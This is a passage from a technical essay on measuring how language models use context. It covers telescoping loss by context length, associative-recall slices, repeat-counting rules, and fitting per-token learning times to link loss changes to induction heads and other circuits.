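A more direct remedy is to hold the target token fixed and change how much text the model sees before it. Let ℓ(k) be the loss on one particular token when the model receives only the k tokens immediately before it. The gain from the kth token back is ℓ(k−1) − ℓ(k), and the gains add up:

ℓ(0) − ℓ(K) = [ℓ(0) − ℓ(1)] + [ℓ(1) − ℓ(2)] + … + [ℓ(K−1) − ℓ(K)]

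This is called a telescoping sum because every loss between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Researchers can also group the gains into wider bands of distance without changing the total.

As an invented example, take the surname in the second mention of "Marta Okafor" in a news article about an election.

| Tokens of context | What the added text contains | Loss on "Okafor" (nats) | Gain (nats) |
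|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 12.0 | |
| 1 | The first name "Marta" | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | The start of the sentence | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | A rival called Lindqvist | 8.3 | −0.3 |
| 100 | The first mention of "Marta Okafor" | 0.9 | 7.4 |
| 500 | The rest of the article | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The gains sum to 11.3 nats, which is 12.0 − 0.7. About 65% of the total comes from text between 51 and 100 tokens back. The band that mentions Lindqvist has a negative gain, because the other surname makes the prediction slightly worse.

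The same sum works for averages over many tokens, and because the targets are identical at every context length, the mix of text can't affect the result. Using the same targets also reduces noise. If single-token losses have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the difference between two averages over 10,000 unrelated tokens has a standard error of about 0.04 nats, a tenth of the in-context learning score. Comparing each token's loss at the two context lengths removes much of that variation, since a rare surname tends to be hard to predict at both.

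An ordinary pass over a 500-token excerpt gives each token's loss at only one context length. To get every token's loss at every length up to 500, researchers have to run the model from every starting point in the text, which takes about 500 times as many passes as using excerpts that don't overlap. Measuring only a few lengths, as in the table, takes much less computation.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, use this difference to connect context length to the aggregate loss. They define the effect of the nth token back by comparing the loss on the same target with n tokens of context and with n − 1. They point out that, in randomly cut text, the average effect equals the difference between neighbouring points on the ordinary curve of loss by index. For such text, the curve therefore gives the average effect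 of truncation without extra scoring, but it doesn't give the effect on any individual token.

If L_n is the mean loss with n tokens of context and g_n = L_(n−1) − L_n is the gain from the nth, their formula for the aggregate loss over a window of T predictions becomes

L = L_0 − Σ g_n × (T − n + 1) / T, summed over n from 1 to T

The formula weights the nth gain by a fraction because only that fraction of the predictions in the window have an nth token back. For example, a window of four predictions might have L_0 = 6.0 and losses of 5.0, 4.5, 4.2 and 4.1 nats after one, two, three and four tokens of context. The gains are 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and their weights are 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The formula gives 6.0 − 1.0 − 0.375 − 0.15 − 0.025 = 4.45, which is also the plain average of the four losses.

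In a window of 512 predictions, 90% have at least 50 tokens of preceding text, but only 2.5% have at least 500. A circuit that copies over long distances can therefore account for a small share of the aggregate loss because few predictions have enough context for it to act on. The same circuit's share would grow with longer windows.

### How the gain depends on distance

Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of text from TinyStories and Wikipedia, and measured how the loss depends on context length. As the training data grew, the curves of loss against context length converged towards a limit, especially at short lengths. The researchers interpret this limit as a property of the text, namely the uncertainty about the next token that remains given the previous n tokens. The part of that uncertainty that more context can remove shrinks as n^(−γ), with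 γ about 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for Wikipedia. On TinyStories, doubling the context therefore reduces this part by about 20%.

They theorize that a model can use a token n places back only once it has seen enough text to distinguish real correlations at that distance from chance. The correlations weaken as n^(−β), and the sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so the data needed grows as n^(2β). With their β of 0.88 for TinyStories, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much data. They combine the two exponents, γ and β, to predict that the reducible part of the aggregate loss falls as D^(−γ/(2β)), where D is the amount of data and γ/(2β) is 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for Wikipedia. The exponents they measured from trained models agree with both predictions over most of the range they tested.

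This theory bears on the 75% argument because it describes how models could learn to use more distant context without any particular circuit appearing. If it extends to longer distances, a model needs almost 60 times as much data to use tokens 500 back as to use tokens 50 back. The in-context learning score should then rise gradually over a wide range of training. Instead, most of the rise happens while the number of training tokens roughly doubles, which suggests that something more discrete also happens.

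I would not put much weight on this comparison, though. Cagnetta and colleagues trained separate models on datasets of different sizes, whereas the in-context learning score is measured over the course of single runs. Even their largest datasets only let models use a few tens of tokens of context, so the range of context lengths they tested ends roughly where the range covered by the score begins.

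*A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) measures how much more context at distance d lowers a language model's perplexity on a target than the same words in scrambled order, which separates the effect of word order from that of the words themselves. Across ten written and spoken corpora from six language families, this benefit fell approximately as 1/d, with a mean exponent of 1.04. With an exponent of 1, context between 5 and 50 tokens back has about as much total influence as context between 50 and 500 tokens back, which fits the choice to plot loss against the logarithm of the index. But the benefit is a reduction in perplexity, so researchers can't add it up across distances as they could with gains in nats.

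The scrambled baseline matters for copying circuits. Scrambling the text preserves the topic and people's names but separates "Marta" from "Okafor", so an induction head that looks for what followed "Marta" would usually find the wrong word. An earlier study by O'Connor and Andreas, which Olsson and colleagues discuss, also found that preserving word order in the context is important. We'd expect this result if models use induction heads, but also if they use grammar or keep track of who did what to whom.

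### What truncation distorts

A model trained on long contexts isn't necessarily the best predictor from short ones. Kaplan and colleagues also trained models on contexts of only eight tokens, and even modestly sized ones beat their largest 1,024-token models on very early tokens, because they could devote all their capacity to those tokens. A long-context model's loss with eight tokens of context is therefore higher than it needs to be. Using that loss as the baseline overstates the gain from additional text, because some of the gain only makes up for the model's lack of specialisation in short contexts.

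Truncation may also raise the loss simply because it makes the input unlike the training data. This can happen if every training text began at the start of a document and the truncated input begins mid-sentence. It is less of a problem if the training text was cut at random points. Even then, truncation makes an ordinary word the first token, which induction heads attend to when they find no match. Truncation also moves the target to an earlier position, which could matter in models that learn a separate vector for each position.

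Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training a separate model for each context length, but then the models differ in all their weights. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the loss varies by roughly 0.02 nats between runs with different random seeds. Extending the context from 450 to 500 tokens also lowers the loss by about 0.02 nats, at the average rate implied by a score of 0.4 nats, so comparing a single pair of models wouldn't reliably detect the improvement. Retraining can also produce odd results. O'Connor and Andreas found that deleting every word except the nouns sometimes improved the loss, but only in models retrained on altered text.

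Even a perfect truncation experiment has to add the context in some order, and the order affects how the gain is divided between parts of the context. Suppose "Marta Okafor" appears both 60 and 300 tokens before the target. When researchers extend the context backwards, the nearer mention gets nearly all the gain and the farther one almost none. If they deleted only the nearer mention, the model could copy from the farther one instead, and the loss would hardly change. The gain from distant text is therefore how much it lowers the loss once the model has all the nearer text. The model may still use distant text when this gain is small. For example, an induction head might be attending to both mentions.

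### Comparing architectures by position

Curves of loss by token index can also show where in the context one architecture beats another. Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, recurrent networks that read text one token at a time and compress what they have read into a state of fixed size. With the same training data and context length, LSTMs predicted early tokens as well as transformers did but predicted later ones less well. Small and large transformers differ in nearly the opposite way, with most of the gap in loss appearing within the first ten tokens.

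An LSTM has no attention heads, so it can't have induction heads. Its higher loss on later tokens is consistent with transformers gaining from copying, but equally consistent with the LSTM's fixed-size state losing information, such as the article's topic or the name of its subject. Like the comparison between one-layer and deeper transformers, this one changes too much at once to isolate a circuit's contribution.

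Cagnetta and colleagues more recently found agreement between models instead, when they repeated their TinyStories measurements with two kinds of GPT-2-style transformer, a LLaMA-style transformer and two models that aren't transformers, Mamba and infini-gram. Mamba also carries information forward in a fixed-size state, while infini-gram predicts the next token by looking up matching strings in its training text. With enough data, the curves of loss by context length approached the same limit for all five.

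Infini-gram has no attention heads or layers, so if it and a transformer gain the same amount from the tenth token back, we can't infer from the size of that gain which mechanism produced it. But the agreement covers only short contexts. The main TinyStories fit uses lengths from 1 to 16 tokens, where grammar and common phrases probably account for most of the gain. Comparing the same architectures at several hundred tokens would be more informative, because that is where LSTMs fell behind and where induction heads should matter most.

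### Why a gain from distant context names no circuit

In the election article example, the 7.4-nat drop in loss from the first mention of "Marta Okafor" looks like the work of an induction head, which would match the second "Marta" to the first and predict the surname that followed it. But the loss would also fall if the model made every name in the article more likely. Olsson and colleagues describe basic copying heads that could do part of this. These heads raise the probability of words that have already appeared, without checking what came before them, and exist even in one-layer models. The model might also recall the surname from the earlier passage's description of Marta Okafor as the candidate, instead of matching her first name.

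Most tokens have no earlier mention to copy. Distant text can still make some words more likely by showing that the author is British, the article is satirical, or the story takes place in winter. The gain measured by truncating the context includes both these effects and copying.

Distance doesn't distinguish these uses either, because a name may recur after 10 tokens or 400, and a topic can matter at either distance. To attribute part of the gain to induction heads, researchers have to disable the heads and measure how much of the gain disappears.

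## Splitting loss by whether the text repeats

An induction head can only copy what has already appeared, so splitting tokens by whether they repeat earlier text matches what the circuit does more closely than splitting them by position. Olsson and colleagues tried this informally on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. They compared each token's loss at the start and end of the transition in which induction heads form, and found that most of the changes involved text that occurs several times in the passage.

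They also followed two tokens throughout training. The loss on "leys", the last of four tokens in the repeated phrase "The Dursleys", falls sharply during the transition. The loss on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" rises, because the model predicts another "Dursley".

We'd expect both changes from an induction head, but the rise in loss on "Potter" is more specific evidence. A model could get better at "leys" for many reasons. It's harder to explain why a model that is improving at English in general would get worse at "Potter" by predicting the word that copying would suggest. But two tokens from one paragraph can't show how much copying contributes to the average loss. Measuring that requires a rule that a program can apply to millions of tokens.

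### Associative-recall hits

Arora and colleagues used such a rule in their comparison of attention with gated convolutions. Each token forms a pair, called a bigram, with the token before it. They counted the token as an associative-recall hit, or AR hit, if the same bigram had already appeared in the context and occurred at most 1,250 times in the 10 billion tokens of training data.

The cut-off excludes common bigrams such as "of the". Almost any long text repeats them, but a model can predict "the" after "of" from its training alone, without looking back. With the cut-off, AR hits make up 6.4% of the tokens in the test text, which comes from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books, code and papers.

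One of their examples shows a failure of recall. A passage introduces David Musa Pidcock and mentions him again about 700 tokens later. After the second "David", the attention model correctly predicts the start of "Musa", while RWKV, one of the gated-convolution models, predicts "Cameron". "Cameron" is a sensible guess in a text about British politics, but it doesn't reflect the earlier mention.

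Arora and colleagues report a slice share, which is the difference in loss on AR hits times 0.064, divided by the difference in overall loss. The following losses are in nats and come from their models with 125 to 169 million parameters. "Long convolution" is a simpler model without gating.

| Model | AR hits | Other tokens | All tokens | Published share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.77 | 2.52 | 2.40 | |
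| Long convolution | 3.24 | 2.80 | 2.83 | 40.1% |
| H3 | 1.91 | 2.53 | 2.49 | 88.4% |
| Hyena | 1.61 | 2.51 | 2.45 | 100.0% |
| RWKV | 1.74 | 2.51 | 2.45 | 100.0% |

The headline figure of 82% matches the average share for H3, Hyena and RWKV at three model sizes, but the shares vary widely. At the smallest size, about 70 million parameters, the three shares average 61%, compared with 96% for the models in the table. The average excludes the long-convolution models, which have shares of 40% to 44%.

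The share measures how concentrated a model's gap to attention is on AR hits, so a model can have a low share and still be bad at recall. The long-convolution model in the table is 2.47 nats worse than attention on AR hits, about three times Hyena's deficit of 0.84. Its share is less than half of Hyena's because it also predicts the other tokens much worse.

The Hyena row also shows how sensitive these percentages are to rounding. Using the losses in the table, AR hits contribute 0.064 × (1.61 − 0.77) = 0.054 nats to a gap of 2.45 − 2.40 = 0.05 nats. That is about 108%, which the formula caps at the published 100%. Because the losses are rounded to two decimals, the true gap could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.06 nats, which would put the share between 90% and 134%.

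The 103% calculated earlier uses the published perplexities, which have more digits but are still slightly inconsistent. Averaging the attention model's two slices, weighted by 6.4% and 93.6%, gives a loss of 2.410 nats, while its published overall perplexity corresponds to 2.399. Calculating the gap from the slices instead of the overall perplexities raises Hyena's share to 131%. The published share for a larger Hyena model, 98.2%, is also hard to reproduce, since that model's perplexities give about 65%. When the whole gap is only 0.05 nats, small inconsistencies change the share a lot. The results support the claim that rare repeats account for most of the gap in most of these models, but not a figure as precise as 82%.

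Hyena predicts the other tokens slightly better than attention does, perhaps because it is larger (158 million parameters versus 125 million). It may also be because the attention model sometimes copies when it shouldn't, as with "Mrs Potter", and those mistakes fall among the other tokens.

Extra parameters alone don't easily close the gap on AR hits. An attention model with 70 million parameters has a perplexity of 2.41 on them, compared with 3.43 for a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on five times as much text. This shows that attention matters for recall, but not which attention heads are responsible, because the comparison uses only the models' predictions.

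### What counts as a repeat

The fraction of text that counts as repeated depends heavily on the rule used. In *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) left some tokens out of a model's training loss so that training would not reward copying. Their main rule excludes every token that completes a repeated bigram, however common the bigram is. This covers 31.7% of their training text, which also comes from the Pile.

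They also tried approximate matching, which compares tokens by their embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent them. Tokens with related uses tend to have similar embeddings. For example, "National" with and without a space in front are different tokens, but their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The approximate rule selects a token if both it and the token before it have a similarity above 0.3 with the corresponding tokens of an earlier pair. This covers 52.5% of the text.

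| Rule | Fraction of tokens | What it includes wrongly | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated bigram, at most 1,250 times in training | 6.4% | Rare pairs that are predictable anyway, such as the last piece of an unusual word | Common pairs that copying still helps with, such as "New York"; paraphrase |
| Any repeated bigram | 31.7% | "of the" and other pairs familiar from training | Spelling variants, synonyms and paraphrase |
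| Approximately repeated bigram | 52.5% | Unrelated words with somewhat similar embeddings | Translations, and paraphrases that change the word order |

If the two measurements on the Pile are roughly comparable, only about a fifth of repeated bigrams are rare enough to be AR hits. The rest include bigrams like "of the", but also ones like "New York", which is far too common in training to qualify even though "New" could also begin "New Zealand" or "New Jersey". In an article that has already mentioned New York several times, an induction head can still improve the prediction of "York" a lot, and the cut-off leaves out that improvement.

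Dropping the cut-off has the opposite problem of counting positions that induction might get wrong. The 31.7% is better read as an upper limit on what exact copying based on the current token could get right. Şahin and colleagues interpret it as the fraction of positions that induction could have predicted correctly by copying, but a repeated bigram only means that the right answer has followed the current token at least once before. If twenty different words have followed "of" in a text, an induction head has twenty words to copy, and "the" is just one of them.

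The approximate rule is meant to catch more of the copying that exact matching misses, but its threshold of 0.3 is low. Şahin and colleagues note that many tokens pass it merely because they belong to the same language, while words in different languages usually fall below it. The rule therefore tends to miss the kind of match used by the translation head that Olsson and colleagues found. A fixed embedding also can't reflect the meaning of a whole phrase, so "the minister resigned" and "her departure from government" wouldn't match.

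The length of the text matters as well. Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, counts repeats by subtracting the number of distinct blocks from the total number of blocks. "Banana", for example, has five two-letter blocks, of which three are distinct, so two are repeats. Applied to bigrams of tokens, this gives

fraction of tokens that repeat = 1 − distinct bigrams / all bigrams

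The fraction of bigrams that have already appeared tends to rise as a text gets longer. In the novels Tanaka-Ishii studied, the number of repeats depended mainly on the length of the text. A model tested on windows of 16,000 tokens will therefore usually have more to copy than one tested on windows of 2,000, even on the same books.

### Selecting tokens by the answer

All three rules use the correct next token to decide whether a token belongs in the slice, a problem that a better threshold can't fix. An induction head doesn't have that information. It raises the probability of "Dursley" after a repeated "Mrs" whatever comes next, but the token counts as a repeat only if "Dursley" is correct. Measuring copying only on repeats therefore leaves out the cases where the head raises the probability of the wrong token.

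Suppose copying would suggest a next token at 25% of the positions in a text. The suggestion is right at 10% of all positions, where copying lowers the loss by 2.0 nats, and wrong at 15%, where copying raises it by 0.3 nats. The right suggestions lower the average loss by 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.20 nats and the wrong ones raise it by 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 nats, so the net improvement is 0.155 nats. Counting only the right suggestions gives 0.20 nats, which overstates the improvement by 29%.

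A wrong guess from copying usually raises the loss by less than a right guess lowers it. For example, copying might raise a candidate token's probability from 0.02 to 0.50. If the candidate is right, the loss falls by ln 25, or 3.2 nats. If it is wrong, the other tokens now share a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.98. If they all shrink by the same factor, the loss on the correct token rises by ln(0.98 / 0.50), or 0.67 nats. Copying with this much confidence therefore lowers the average loss if it is right more than about 17% of the time. A model can benefit from copying even if most of its guesses are wrong, but the more often they are wrong, the more an average over only the right guesses overstates the benefit.

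The remedy is to slice on the trigger, the situation in which an induction head would act, without regard to the token being predicted. The simplest slice contains every token whose preceding token has already appeared in the context. It includes both "Dursley" and "Potter" after a repeated "Mrs". In the example above, this slice contains 25% of the tokens and its mean loss falls by 0.62 nats, which gives the correct net improvement of 0.25 × 0.62 = 0.155 nats.

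The frequency cut-off needs the same correction, because the frequency of a bigram depends on its second token, which is the token the model has to predict. Researchers can instead check the frequency of the bigram that copying would produce. At the first "Mrs Potter", that bigram is "Mrs Dursley", so they would use the frequency of "Mrs Dursley" to decide whether "Potter" belongs in the slice.

A trigger slice has the disadvantage of being much larger. Words such as "the" and "of" recur constantly, and the model may improve its predictions after them for reasons unrelated to copying. Excluding triggers whose suggested bigram is common reduces this problem. Reporting hits and misses within the slice separately also helps, because copying should improve predictions on hits and worsen them by a smaller amount on misses.

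In another experiment, Arora and colleagues used a trigger of this kind to build a model. They started with BaseConv, a minimal gated-convolution model, and added three attention layers that were active only at positions whose current token had already appeared. Perplexity fell from 12.90 to 11.06, almost as low as the attention model's 11.01. When they activated attention at random positions instead, perplexity fell only to 12.13.

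A calculation from their perplexities suggests that the AR-hit slice leaves out more than half of the improvement from the trigger-based attention. Better predictions of AR hits lowered the average loss by about 0.075 nats, and better predictions of other tokens lowered it by about 0.081 nats. Some of the improvement on other tokens probably came from copying common pairs, although attention can also help in other ways. The version with random positions also lowered the loss on these tokens, but by less than half as much.

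Selecting by the answer also affects the tokens left after researchers exclude repeats. Şahin and colleagues calculated the in-context learning score using only 50th and 500th tokens that don't complete a repeated bigram. They report that the use of context on these tokens improves gradually during training, without a jump. This bears on the objection that other mechanisms might form alongside induction heads and contribute to the jump in the ordinary score. If such mechanisms mainly helped with text that doesn't repeat, we'd expect a jump on these tokens too.

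But this slice excludes the hits and keeps every miss. Once induction heads form, they raise the loss on some misses, probably more often at token 500 than at token 50, because more words have already appeared by then. That would lower the score and could hide a sudden improvement from another mechanism. The gradual rise is therefore evidence against a large shared cause, but it doesn't rule one out.

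### Distance between the occurrences

Most AR hits test recall over short distances. Arora and colleagues found that the number of hits falls roughly as a power law with the distance to the earlier occurrence, and that most are within 100 tokens of it. A model that recalls text accurately from 50 tokens back but poorly from 1,500 can therefore still have a low average loss on AR hits. In one of their examples, about the computer game SubSpace, both Hyena and the attention model complete the name when it appeared recently, but only the attention model does after a gap of more than 1,000 tokens.

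In *Latest Exact Match Attention*, Brösamle (2026) measured the loss on repeated rare bigrams separately for each range of distances, up to 16,000 tokens. The paper introduces LEMA, a form of attention where each head looks up only the most recent position that exactly matches its query. It compares LEMA with ordinary transformers and with gated DeltaNet (GDN), which compresses all earlier tokens into a fixed-size state. The largest models have 834 to 892 million parameters.

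To measure how much a model gains from an earlier occurrence of a bigram, we need to estimate what the loss would be without it. Brösamle warns that comparing against the loss at the bigram's first appearance is confounded by the amount of available context. Suppose that the second half of an unusual name has a loss of 9 nats at token 300, where the name first appears, and 1 nat when it appears again at token 9,000. By then the model has read much more about the subject, so its loss might have fallen to 7 nats even without the earlier mention. In that case the earlier mention reduced the loss by 6 nats, rather than the 8 nats we get by comparing the two appearances.

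This error probably grows with the distance between the two occurrences. A bigram that repeats after 10,000 tokens has at least 10,000 more tokens of context the second time, whereas one that repeats after 50 tokens may have almost the same context both times. A first-occurrence baseline would therefore tend to overstate long-distance recall.

Brösamle instead keeps the second occurrence where it is and replaces every earlier occurrence of the bigram with random tokens, sampled according to their frequency. This leaves the target, its position and nearly all of the context unchanged. At distances of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, the LEMA model's loss is 2.1 nats below this baseline, while GDN's is only 0.7 nats below. At short distances, GDN has a lower loss than the LEMA model. The ordinary transformer does very well even at long distances.

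This baseline is imperfect because random tokens make the surrounding text slightly less coherent, and other mentions of just one of the two words stay in place. The result also measures how much the earlier occurrence helps the whole model, not a particular circuit. GDN also benefits, even though it has no ordinary attention heads.

At longer distances, a different continuation is also more likely to appear in between. In the *Harry Potter* passage, "Mrs Dursley" appears again soon after "Mrs Potter", so "Dursley" repeats an earlier continuation but not the most recent one. A model that retrieves both names still has to rank them. Brösamle excludes such cases by requiring that the bigram's first token not appear with another continuation between the two occurrences.

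Arora and colleagues' definition allows these cases, and Brösamle found that they become much more common with distance. They make up 16% of the targets at distances below 128 tokens, but 72% between 8,000 and 16,000. When Brösamle includes them, every model's loss rises more steeply with distance, and the gains over the baseline in the farthest range shrink to 0.9 nats for LEMA and 0.3 for GDN. A curve of loss on AR hits by distance therefore reflects both the difficulty of remembering the earlier text and the difficulty of choosing between the several continuations it suggests.

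The stricter rule is better for measuring memory but worse for measuring how much copying contributes to the average loss. It keeps only the repeats where copying the latest continuation gives the right answer, so it selects for successes even more strongly than the AR-hit rule.

Recall over long distances barely affects the average loss. In Brösamle's test text, 117,588 targets repeat after 32 to 64 tokens, but only 740 repeat after 8,000 to 16,000. With windows of 16,384 tokens, GDN has a slightly lower average loss than the ordinary transformer (2.470 nats compared with 2.476), although its recall over long distances is far worse.

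Average loss can improve during training while recall gets worse. When Brösamle trained a small LEMA model on five times as much text, its average loss fell by 0.09 nats, but its loss on repeated rare bigrams rose at every distance. The improvement in average loss must therefore have come from other tokens. The ordinary transformer and GDN improved on both measures with the same additional training, so Brösamle treats the result as a weakness of LEMA's training method.

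## Grouping tokens by when they are learned

Researchers can group tokens whose loss falls at the same time during training, then look for what those tokens have in common and what changed inside the model at that point. Unlike splitting loss by position or by repetition, this method does not require guessing beforehand which tokens a circuit helps predict.

### Training as a path through token losses

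The grouping starts from a table of losses with one row per checkpoint and one column per contextualized token. Olsson and colleagues picked one random token from each of their 10,000 excerpts and used the same tokens for every model. Each row is a per-token loss vector, which lists one checkpoint's losses on those 10,000 tokens. They used twelve small models with 200 checkpoints each, so their table had 2,400 rows.

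We can treat each row as a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions, and a training run as a path through that space. Olsson and colleagues drew this path using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the points differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation. Plotting every checkpoint along these two directions gives a flat picture of the run.

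In models with more than one layer, but not in the one-layer model, the path turned abruptly in the same window in which induction heads formed. The path turns when the relative rates of improvement on different tokens change. If the loss on "leys" falls half as fast as the loss on "the" early in training, the path stays straight as long as that ratio holds, however quickly the model learns. If the loss on "leys" then falls by 1.5 nats while the loss on "the" falls by 0.02, the path turns. The turn is evidence that the model began to improve on a different set of tokens, which the bump in the average loss can't show by itself.

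Each principal component is a weighted mixture of all 10,000 tokens, in which the tokens with the largest changes count most, so the components don't sort tokens into groups. A chart of two components also leaves out any movement in other directions. Grouping tokens by time requires a number for each token that describes when its loss fell.

### Fitting a learning time to each token

Wang and colleagues get this number by fitting an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, to each token's loss. They write a for the position along the horizontal axis, such as the training step, and approximate the loss on token i as

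ℓ_i(a) ≈ ℓ_i,post + Δ_i × [1 − σ(λ_i (a − τ_i))], where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The curve starts on a high plateau, drops, and levels off at ℓ_i,post. The learning time τ_i is the midpoint of the drop, Δ_i is its size in nats, and λ_i is its sharpness. Going from 10% to 90% of the drop takes about 4.4 / λ_i, so a larger λ_i means a more sudden improvement. Δ_i can also be negative, for tokens that the model gets worse at predicting.

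The rate at which this loss falls is a bell-shaped pulse centred on the learning time:

−dℓ_i/da ≈ (Δ_i λ_i / 4) × sech²(λ_i (a − τ_i) / 2)

The area under the pulse is Δ_i. If a token's loss drops by 4 nats with a sharpness of 2 per thousand steps, the loss falls fastest at the token's learning time, at 2 nats per thousand steps. The middle 80% of the drop takes about 2,200 steps.

The aggregate loss is the mean of the token losses, so its rate of fall is the mean of the pulses. Wang and colleagues then simplify. They shift every pulse so that its centre is at zero and average them into one shared pulse, g. They also record p(τ), the distribution of learning times. If the pulses are similar enough to replace with g, then

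−dL/da ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(a − τ) dτ

This operation, called a convolution, places a copy of g at every learning time, scales each copy by the fraction of tokens with that learning time, and adds up the copies. The average loss falls faster when more tokens are near their learning times.

### How abrupt drops make a smooth curve

In an invented example, the losses of four tokens each drop from 5 nats to 1, with a sharpness of 2 per thousand steps. The tokens' learning times are 2, 4, 6 and 8 thousand steps.

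| Thousands of steps | Token 1 (τ = 2) | Token 2 (τ = 4) | Token 3 (τ = 6) | Token 4 (τ = 8) | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | 4.93 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.48 |
| 3 | 1.48 | 4.52 | 4.99 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 3.00 | 4.93 | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 1.48 | 4.52 | 4.99 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 3.00 | 4.93 | 2.50 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.48 | 4.52 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 3.00 | 1.52 |

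Each token makes about three quarters of its improvement within a thousand steps of its learning time, but the mean loss falls in an almost straight line, by about 0.5 nats every thousand steps. The mean would look much the same if all four tokens had improved steadily at that rate, so we can't tell from it whether learning was abrupt.

Under a scaling law, the loss falls more slowly as training continues. If every token's loss drops by the same amount when it is learned, fewer tokens must be learned per step later in training. For example, if the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to a^(−0.5) at step a, it falls at a rate proportional to a^(−1.5). The number of tokens learned per step must then fall to about 35% of its previous value each time the step count doubles.

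### What the sigmoid fits show

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the aggregate loss follows a power law because of overall training dynamics such as optimization noise, because each token's loss follows a power law, or because tokens are learned at different times. They trained more than 110 models on a mixture of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code, with a separate set of experiments for each of three scaling axes. The experiments covered up to 6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, but no single model reached both.

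| Axis | Models trained | What varied | What "learning time" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | One main run with 1.5 billion parameters | Progress through 300 billion tokens | The step at which the loss drops |
| Amount of data | 50 runs with 290 million parameters | 1 to 35 billion training tokens | The amount of data at which it drops |
| Model size | 60 runs on 10 billion tokens | Roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters | The compute per token at which it drops |

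On all three axes, the learning times had a long tail that roughly followed a power law, and the convolution closely matched the measured rate of loss reduction. The first axis follows one network through training, so a researcher can match a drop in a token's loss to a head forming in the same model. The other two axes don't allow this because they compare separately trained models.

The appendices give results for a much smaller model, with 19 million parameters. Across four combinations of training text and tokenizer, the reconstruction explained 95.5% to 98.8% of the variance in the rate of loss reduction. These figures measure only the fit to the average, and individual tokens can fit a sigmoid poorly and still average out to the right curve.

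The convolution also works only if early and late drops have similar sizes and widths. Wang and colleagues compared seven kinds of text and found that each kind's median drop was within 5% of the overall median, and its median sharpness within 16%. The average pulses had nearly identical shapes, with cosine similarities of at least 0.999. If these averages use the fitted sigmoids, some of this similarity comes from the method, because all fitted pulses are symmetric bells that differ only in height and width.

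On average, the model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages earliest, then those from mathematics, and code last. It learned common tokens before rare ones. Wang and colleagues also measured how much preceding text the model needs to recover 90% of its full-context performance on a token. The more text it needed for a token, the later it learned that token on average, and this trend continued through tokens that needed more than 256 tokens of context.

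This trend could arise because the model gradually learns to use longer contexts or because induction heads form suddenly, and the average learning time for each context length can't distinguish between these explanations.

We may also learn little about induction heads from the long run because they form too early. In the models of Olsson and colleagues, the transition happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, less than 2% of the way through a run of 300 billion. If Wang and colleagues' model formed its induction heads after a similar amount of text, it did so during the learning-rate warm-up, which was the first 10% of the run. Their power law describes the loss after an initial transient stage. A circuit that improves many tokens at once should produce a peak in the distribution of learning times, but the power law could hold with or without such a peak at the start.

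### Using learning times to speed up training

Wang and colleagues also tested whether learning times can help choose training data. They trained a 290-million-parameter reference model and estimated learning times for a billion sampled tokens. Predicting a token requires the preceding text, so they reweighted whole passages rather than single tokens. They ranked passages by the fraction of their tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800, then continued training from step 2,000 with more of the high-ranked passages and fewer of the low-ranked ones. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

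A second version extrapolated each passage's loss curve and repeatedly shifted the mixture towards passages whose loss was predicted to fall most. It reached the same losses about 1.12 times as fast. These experiments support the idea that a model benefits most from text it is just about to learn. They used no information about which circuits do the learning, so they can't confirm a claim about a particular circuit.

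In an experiment on synthetic arithmetic problems, moving 10 percentage points of the training mixture to problems the model was about to learn let it reach a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. The reweighting made learning times earlier but left the height of the typical pulse about the same. A token's learning time therefore depends partly on what else is in the training data.

The order of learning was more stable than the learning times. Wang and colleagues trained one model on an even mixture of easy and hard arithmetic problems and another on mostly easy ones. Of 10,000 test problems, 5,955 had a main drop visible in both runs, and the orders in which the two models learned these problems had a correlation of 0.87. The orders differed more for problems learned later, so a narrow group of problems learned late in training is less reliable than one learned early.

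### Do token curves repeat between runs?

A group is only worth explaining if it would appear again in another training run. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, tested this with five GPT-2-style models of 124 million parameters, each trained with a different random seed and order of training text. They saved 222 checkpoints per run and tracked a million tokens that the models hadn't trained on.

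For many tokens, the loss rose and fell suddenly at similar points in all five runs. A typical token's loss curve in a second run resembled its curve in the first more closely than 99.93% of other tokens' curves did. Because the runs used different seeds and data orders, neither the random initial weights nor the particular examples seen at that moment can explain the changes they share. Chang and colleagues conclude that some improvements become possible only once the model has reached a certain state, as we'd expect if one mechanism has to form before another.

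Even when a token's curve repeats this well, you can't identify the token from its curve alone. If the percentage applied to the full million tokens, about 700 other tokens would have curves closer to it than the curve from the token's own second run.

Chang and colleagues smoothed each loss curve with up to 25 straight segments instead of a sigmoid, because individual curves often have both peaks and dips. They defined a token's age of acquisition as the point where its smoothed loss first gets halfway from the level of random guessing to its minimum. These ages had an average correlation of 0.84 between runs. Token frequency explained 76% of their variance. Adding five other properties, including context length and the token's probability given the previous four tokens, raised this only to 78%.

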